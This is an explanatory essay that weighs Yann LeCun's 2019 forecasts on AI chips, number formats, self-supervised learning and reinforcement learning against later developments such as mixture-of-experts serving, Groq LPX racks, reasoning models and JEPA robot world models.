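The active parameter count for V4.1-Flash applies to decode. During prefill it is only 8 billion, because most of the prompt goes through just the first half of the layers.

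A small batch also loses much of the saving in memory traffic. DeepSeek-V3 has to read 37 billion weights for one token. If tokens chose their experts at random, the chance that a batch of 100 tokens would not need a given expert would be (31/32)¹⁰⁰, or about 4 per cent, so the server would have to read about 96 per cent of the experts. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) likewise concludes that a mixture of experts needs significantly more users than an ordinary model to reach the same economy of scale. The saving in arithmetic remains, since each token goes through only eight selected experts.

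Companies get these batches by spreading the experts over many chips and pooling users' requests. With Kimi K3 on 32 chips, each chip holds 28 experts, and every user's tokens go to whichever chips hold the experts they need. Atlas Cloud, reposting DeepSeek's description of its own system, says such high sparsity requires "an extremely large overall batch size". This favours companies with many users and is nearly the opposite of what LeCun told chip designers to prepare for.

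Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, gave a more specific forecast at the same conference a year later. He described very large networks in which a router would activate only a few components, called experts, for each example. The router and experts would be trained together. Google researchers had published such a network in 2017, using two or three experts out of as many as 2,048, and Dean reported that it was about nine times as efficient to train as a comparable ordinary network. He expected these larger networks to run on large systems of AI accelerators and didn't argue that matrix products would become less important. He was less accurate about the experts themselves. He imagined that they would have different structures and that some might search for better designs while in use, but the experts in today's models have the same structure and differ only in their weights.

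Dean and LeCun both expected networks to do more work on harder inputs. Reasoning models now do this by generating more intermediate steps before they answer. But they run the same network for every token, so a server can process a hard problem and an easy one in the same batch.

### Nvidia's chip for small batches

In 2026 Nvidia brought out the Groq 3 LPX, a rack of 256 processors designed for small batches. The chips come from Groq, most of whose engineers have moved to Nvidia. Large batches make good use of a chip, but each user waits longer for the next token. The rack is mainly meant to speed up AI agents, which may call a model hundreds of times in one task, so these delays add up.

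Groq's chips keep the weights in fast memory on the chip. According to Nvidia, each chip has 500 megabytes of this memory and can read it at 150 trillion bytes a second, about 45 times the speed of an H100's memory. Nvidia's technical description gives 9.6 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second for a tray of eight chips, or 1.2 quadrillion per chip, so each chip can do 8 operations for each byte it reads. An 8-bit weight is one byte, so a batch of *B* inputs supplies 2*B* operations per byte, and the chip needs a batch of only 4. The H100 still needs about 295 at 8 bits, because its computing rate doubles when the weights are half the size.

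Even a single user can thus keep a quarter of the arithmetic units busy, if the weights arrive at full speed. The research firm Artificial Analysis measured 3,431 tokens a second on Gemma 4, an ordinary model with 31 billion weights, after a prompt of 100,000 tokens. Nvidia says today's most popular agent tools run at around 60 tokens a second. The rack could read all of Gemma's weights in a microsecond or two, yet each token took about 290 microseconds, so memory speed was evidently no longer the main limit. Nvidia explains that with very small batches, coordinating the chips can take more time than dividing the work among them saves.

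The drawback is that a whole rack has only 128 gigabytes of fast memory, so Kimi K3 would fill about eleven racks even at 4 bits per weight. Nvidia therefore sells LPX as a companion to its GPUs. In one arrangement, the GPUs process the prompt and handle attention, while LPX runs the experts. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026) reported that total efficiency falls as LPX takes on more of the work, and that GPUs remain the most efficient choice when delays don't matter. The optional racks did not reach full production until August 2026, when Nvidia named Nebius as the first AI cloud company to adopt them.

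LeCun deserves some credit for seeing the need for hardware that handles small batches well, but he expected that need to come from networks that change shape with every input. Groq's chips are poorly suited to such networks because the compiler fixes the timing of every operation and transfer before the program starts. The chips handle small batches well because their memory is fast, and they still have dedicated units for matrix arithmetic, which LeCun thought would fade.

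### Eight bits, then four

LeCun was too cautious about number formats. He wanted 32 bits for research, and his 8-bit example was for inference only. The H100 uses 8-bit numbers in training as well as inference, and its Transformer Engine sets each layer to 8 or 16 bits, according to Nvidia.

Some models now use 4 bits per number. A common 4-bit format can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives, so small groups of numbers share a scale. For example, if a group contains 0.9, 2.6 and 12 and its scale is 2, the program divides each number by 2 to get 0.45, 1.3 and 6, then rounds these to 0.5, 1.5 and 6. When it multiplies them by 2 to undo the scaling, it gets 1, 3 and 12. V4.1-Flash stores most of its attention cache this way, with one 8-bit scale for every 16 numbers, which averages 4.5 bits per number.

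Such rounding could easily damage a network, so developers let the network adapt during training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes doing this for the expert weights in the later stages of training. The program rounds the weights whenever it uses them, and the network learns weights that still work after rounding. So far this mainly saves memory, because current chips multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one no faster than two 8-bit numbers. Less memory traffic also reduces the batch size a chip needs, from 295 to about 74 for an H100 that reads 4-bit weights and does the arithmetic at 16 bits. Kimi K3 uses 4-bit numbers too, according to SemiAnalysis. These are all small floating-point formats, and the logarithmic format that LeCun favoured hasn't caught on.

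### Memory, graphs and unusual chips

Attention is a version of the searchable memory LeCun described, with the preceding text as the stored material. Basic attention blends all the stored values, but V4.1-Flash scores the stored entries and uses only the best 512, along with the 128 most recent tokens. Selecting entries this way is very nearly the nearest-neighbour lookup on LeCun's list.

Searching a text of up to a million tokens could be slow, so in the second half of the network one layer scans everything and shortlists up to 16,384 positions for later layers to search. Extending the text from 4,000 tokens to a million increases the arithmetic for each new token by only a quarter. The model also has 196 billion weights in tables that need no search. A fixed formula converts the last two, three or four tokens into an address, so the server can fetch the entry from its ordinary memory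 in advance. LeCun was right that such memories would become common and very large. He also expected them to need hardware support, but DeepSeek runs them with specially written software.

Graph networks have spread in chemistry, materials science and weather forecasting, which fits LeCun's modest forecast of an increase. They remain a small part of AI computing and mostly run on GPUs, so they haven't forced chip makers to change their plans. This may be partly because Transformers can do some of the same work. Attention in effect links every token to every other and learns which links matter.

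His doubts about analog and spiking chips have held up well. Intel has built spiking chips for research and several start-ups have tried to sell analog ones, but the GPUs, TPUs and Groq chips that run today's large models are all digital.

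## Did self-supervised learning become the main way to train AI?

Self-supervised learning is now the first and broadest stage of training for nearly every large AI model, as LeCun forecast. But the models learned mostly from text, whereas he expected them to learn from video. Reinforcement learning has become far more important than he thought it would, and the robots and cars he had in mind mostly learn in ways other than self-supervised learning.

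### What one example can teach

LeCun's case rests on how much information each kind of feedback can carry. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely outcomes, so a win or loss at the end of a game carries at most 1 bit. A label chosen from 1,000 categories carries at most about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000), while a page of text carries thousands. In Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord puts the upper bound for text at about 16 bits per token, because a language model chooses each token from up to 100,000 options. A 700-token page therefore carries at most about 11,000 bits. A model that has already learned a lot can partly guess each token from the context, so Ord puts the figure for most of training at about 3 bits per token, or 2,100 per page.

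LeCun argued that a richer signal lets a network learn more from the same number of examples. He wrote that most people learn to drive in about 30 hours, while a system that learned only from rewards would need millions of hours and many crashes. People learn faster, in his view, because they start with a model of the physical world, much of which they acquire by watching in their first nine months.

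However, an upper bound on information is a poor measure of useful knowledge. A page of 3,000 random letters carries about 14,000 bits, several times more than a page of a physics textbook, but a reader learns nothing from it. Video has the same problem on a larger scale, because much of a frame is camera noise or the exact position of leaves. The single bit indicating whether a model's program worked is at least about something the developer wants. The argument shows that self-supervised learning can supply the most information, but only experiments could show whether networks would learn anything worthwhile from it.

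### Text came first

The experiments that settled it used text. Language-model pretraining fits LeCun's definition exactly, because the model predicts one part of its input, the next token, from the part before it. Training minimises

−Σ log p(x_t | x_<t)

where x_t is the token at position *t* and x_<t is everything before it. Suppose that after "The kettle is" the model gives "boiling" a probability of 1/4. Using logarithms to base 2, the loss for that token is 2 bits. Training adjusts the weights to make "boiling" more likely, and at a probability of 1/2 the loss falls to 1 bit. Over trillions of tokens, the model can keep lowering its loss only by picking up grammar, facts and some reasoning. The last line of a worked calculation, for instance, is much easier to predict for a model that can do the sum.

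Two landmark models of this kind appeared within months of LeCun's paper. In October 2018, Google published BERT, which hides about 15 per cent of the tokens in a text and predicts them from the words on both sides. OpenAI announced GPT-2, which predicts the next token, on 14 February 2019, four days before the talk. LeCun cited neither. GPT-2 came too late, since the conference had typeset the paper by 19 December. Omitting BERT is more surprising, because LeCun described one form of common sense as the ability to "fill in the blanks", which is almost exactly BERT's training task. His examples of self-supervised learning were all about video.

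Pretraining has since grown enormously. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in April 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, which would take a person reading day and night about 200,000 years. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that a smaller run, on 14.8 trillion tokens, took 2.66 million GPU-hours, or nearly two months on 2,048 GPUs. Post-training, the later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, took 5,000 GPU-hours, or about two and a half hours on the same GPUs. That figure excludes the computation used for the separate reasoning models from which DeepSeek-V3 learned during post-training.

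Many smaller systems still use supervised learning. A network that ranks advertisements, for example, learns from records of what people clicked. LeCun's word "largely" is therefore right when measured by computing power but doubtful by the number of systems.

### The cherry grew

LeCun considered reinforcement learning good for games but "largely impractical in the real world". Reasoning models are the main evidence against that view. To train one with reinforcement learning, a developer gives a pretrained model a problem with a checkable answer and has it write, say, 16 solutions. If four are right, training makes the tokens in those four slightly more likely and the tokens in the other 12 slightly less likely. Over many problems, the model learns to check its work and abandon approaches that fail.

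LeCun was right that this feedback carries little information. In an Oxford AIGI article, Ord estimates that such training yields less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens, and less than 1 bit per million on the longest tasks. The training still works, partly because mathematics and programming resemble games. A model can make millions of attempts, its mistakes hurt nobody, and a program can check the result. LeCun had named much the same conditions when he explained why reinforcement learning succeeds at chess and Go. He seems to have underestimated how much valuable work meets those conditions.

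The other reason is pretraining. A pass-or-fail reward carries a full bit only if the model succeeds about half the time. At one success in 1,000 attempts, it carries about 0.01 bits. An untrained model picking from 100,000 tokens at random would produce a given ten-token answer once in 10⁵⁰ attempts, so it would practically never get a reward to learn from. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the mathematics and code in its base model's pretraining data helped the model produce plausible solutions often enough for reinforcement learning to pick out the good ones. Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that a lower pretraining loss led to better results after reinforcement learning for Composer, a coding model from the programming software company Cursor.

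Cursor is an extreme example of computing power shifting from pretraining to later training, because it starts from another company's model and specialises in code. Creeta reports in *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend* that about 85 per cent of the computing power behind Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, went into Cursor's own training. The rest went into Kimi K2.5, the pretrained Chinese model on which Cursor built it. Digital Applied reports that post-training for Composer 1.5 had already used more computing power than the base model's pretraining. Both are second-hand accounts of Cursor's claims, and the 85 per cent includes some further pretraining, so the share for reinforcement learning is lower.

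*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tested different ways to split a given computing budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. For a model with 20 million weights, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 per cent as the budget grew. Larger models gained little from extra reinforcement learning, as measured by the chance of at least one right answer in 16 attempts, and more pretraining could help them more. Commercial models are thousands of times larger than the 20-million-weight model, so the percentages may not apply to them.

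Researchers also disagree about how much further reinforcement learning can grow. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale*, Ord calculated from OpenAI's results that it takes 10,000 times more of this training to match the gain from using 100 times more computation per answer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that this estimate is based on limited data.

Cursor has meanwhile run into the weakness LeCun described. Its *Introducing Composer 2.5* calls a single reward for hundreds of thousands of tokens "a noisy signal" for where the model went wrong. If the model tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, Cursor now inserts a hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools. It then trains the model to give each token the same probability without the hint as with it. The model gets feedback on every token in that step, which is much closer to the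 rich signal LeCun wanted.

### Why predicted video blurs

A language model can give every possible next token its own probability. Nobody can do that for video, since even a picture of 64 × 64 pixels, each either black or white, has 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible versions. The simplest alternative is to have the network predict one future frame and penalise the squared difference from the real one.

If a white ball is equally likely to roll left or right, a pixel on the left-hand path will have a brightness of 1 in half of the possible futures and 0 in the other half. If the network predicts a brightness of *c*, its average squared error is ½(1 − *c*)² + ½*c*², which is smallest at *c* = ½. The network therefore draws two half-bright balls, which matches neither future. With thousands of possible futures, the faint balls overlap and form a blur.

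LeCun's remedy in 2019 was to give the network an extra input, called a latent variable, that selects one possible future. Depending on its value, the network might predict a ball on the left or on the right. Modern video generators start from random noise, which plays a similar role, and they produce sharp pictures. But they still have to generate every visual detail, down to individual blades of grass, and that detail doesn't help a robot reach for a cup.

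In 2022 LeCun proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts a summary of the missing part instead of its pixels. An encoder network turns each patch of video into a list of numbers, and a second network, the predictor, estimates the lists for hidden patches from the visible ones. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, a paper LeCun co-wrote, trained such a system to minimise

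‖P(Δ, E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁

Here *x* is the clip with patches removed, *y* is the original clip, Δ marks the gaps, *E* is the encoder and *P* is the predictor. The bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. The encoder learns along with the predictor, so it can drop unpredictable details. It could also make the predictions perfect but useless by giving every clip the same numbers. To prevent this, the targets come from *Ē*, a copy of the encoder that training never adjusts directly. Its weights are a slow-moving average of *E*'s.

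### Robots and cars

LeCun used the words "I predict" only once, about these models. Taken literally, the forecast is very safe, because it covers only robots and cars that plan by predicting the results of their actions, and a predictive model is central to those by definition. The more interesting claim is that leading robots and cars would work this way.

V-JEPA 2 shows that a self-supervised model can be used to control a robot. Assran and colleagues trained the encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, then trained a new predictor on under 62 hours of robot-arm recordings, with no rewards or task descriptions. A person gives the program a picture of the goal. The program samples 800 possible moves and predicts the encoder's summary of the scene after each one. It keeps the moves whose predicted summaries are closest to that of the goal picture, then samples again around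 them. After ten rounds, the robot makes the chosen move and the process starts over.

A robot arm controlled by V-JEPA 2 picked up and placed a cup 80 per cent of the time and a box 65 per cent. The tests took place in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten trials per task in each. Octo, a model that imitates recorded demonstrations, succeeded 15 and 10 per cent of the time. Nvidia's Cosmos, which plans by generating video, took four minutes per move, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, and never completed the task. But V-JEPA 2 needed pictures of two intermediate steps as well as the goal, and the researchers tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked.

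In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) removed the intermediate pictures. They trained predictors of up to 8 billion weights on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot, then compared them with two models from the start-up Physical Intelligence on a real robot arm.

| Model | How the person sets the goal | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion weights | One picture | 67% | 50% | 27% |
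| π0-FAST | Written instruction | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π0.5 | Written instruction | 5% | 0% | 53% |

The comparison is loose because the goals differ in form and only the Physical Intelligence models had extra training on this type of robot. Zholus and colleagues suspect that π0.5 failed at lifting because the word "lift" is rare in that training data. RoboJEPA did worst on the task that most resembles useful work.

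RoboJEPA's steady improvement with size may matter more than these scores. As computing power grew, skills appeared in a consistent order, starting with reaching, then holding an object, then avoiding obstacles. No model could push an object to a target until training passed about 10²² operations. The largest run used 9.5 × 10²² operations, and DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took about 35 times as many as that, by the usual estimate of six operations per active weight per token. But the researchers found that RoboJEPA was already close to the lowest error it could reach with its current data and training, so more computing power alone may not close the gap.

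Most leading robots use vision-language-action models such as π0.5. Developers build these by training a model already pretrained on text and images to copy recordings of people operating robots. Self-supervised learning has therefore entered robotics mainly through language models, and much of the remaining training is imitation.

Self-driving cars come closer to the forecast. They learn to predict where nearby cars and pedestrians will go from recordings that show what happened next, so this part of the system meets LeCun's definition of self-supervised learning. But Tesla's driving network learns largely by imitating human drivers, and the world model that Waymo announced in February 2026 generates rare situations for training and testing. Predictive models are important to both companies' work but not central to it.

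### Is text a dead end?

LeCun thinks the industry is training models to predict the wrong thing. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that at a conference in Paris in July 2026, he called large language models useful but not a route to real intelligence. He argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. As a claim about the quantity of data, this has the same weakness as his 2019 argument, because most of what a child sees in one second is identical to what it saw a second earlier.

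LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is building world models with $1.03 billion from investors, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). In July, its researcher Pascale Fung argued that JEPA has a structural advantage over world models that generate video, according to Leiphone's *AMI Labs 冯雁*. Others have also moved to world models. AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes Louis Castricato, who began to feel he was hitting a dead end in his eighth year of studying language models.

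Results from 2026 make "dead end" hard to defend as a general verdict. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points, The Decoder reported. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a problem about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the late 1970s. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called it the most important result in the field so far that year. LeCun grants that language models handle symbols well, including those of mathematics, but these proofs were new, so the models did more than repeat what people had written.

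LeCun's case is much stronger on physical skill. *RobotWorld* (2026) gave five general-purpose models one attempt each at 84 robot tasks. The best, OpenAI's Astra, completed 16, and all five together completed 21. It is still unclear whether world models trained on video are the answer. RoboJEPA completed its hardest real-world task about a quarter of the time, and robot models built on language models did better on that task.

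### Conversation and common sense

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, less than four years after LeCun spoke of an assistant that could talk about any subject. Today's assistants make mistakes, but they can discuss almost any topic at length, so this forecast came true.

LeCun had assumed that such an assistant would need common sense, and it is harder to say whether today's assistants have it. In *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, an article for the Chinese magazine World Science, 蒋 (2026) reports that Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, says language models often make mistakes when they reason about maps or physical scenes. The article cites a 2024 experiment in which a model trained on directions for New York taxi journeys gave sensible routes but did badly when it had to make a detour. It had apparently learned what directions look like without learning a usable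 map. The experiment suggests that good predictions can hide such gaps, but it is weak evidence about a 2026 assistant, which is trained on far more than taxi routes.

蒋 also complains that a chatbot asked what happens to a glass knocked off a table lectures about potential energy and stress waves, while a five-year-old says that it breaks. But the chatbot evidently has that knowledge too. If common sense means filling in blanks from knowledge of how the world works, language models have a good deal of it, and they got most of it from text. LeCun hypothesized that machines would get it by watching, but the two approaches are hard to compare because no system trained mainly on video can yet hold such a conversation.
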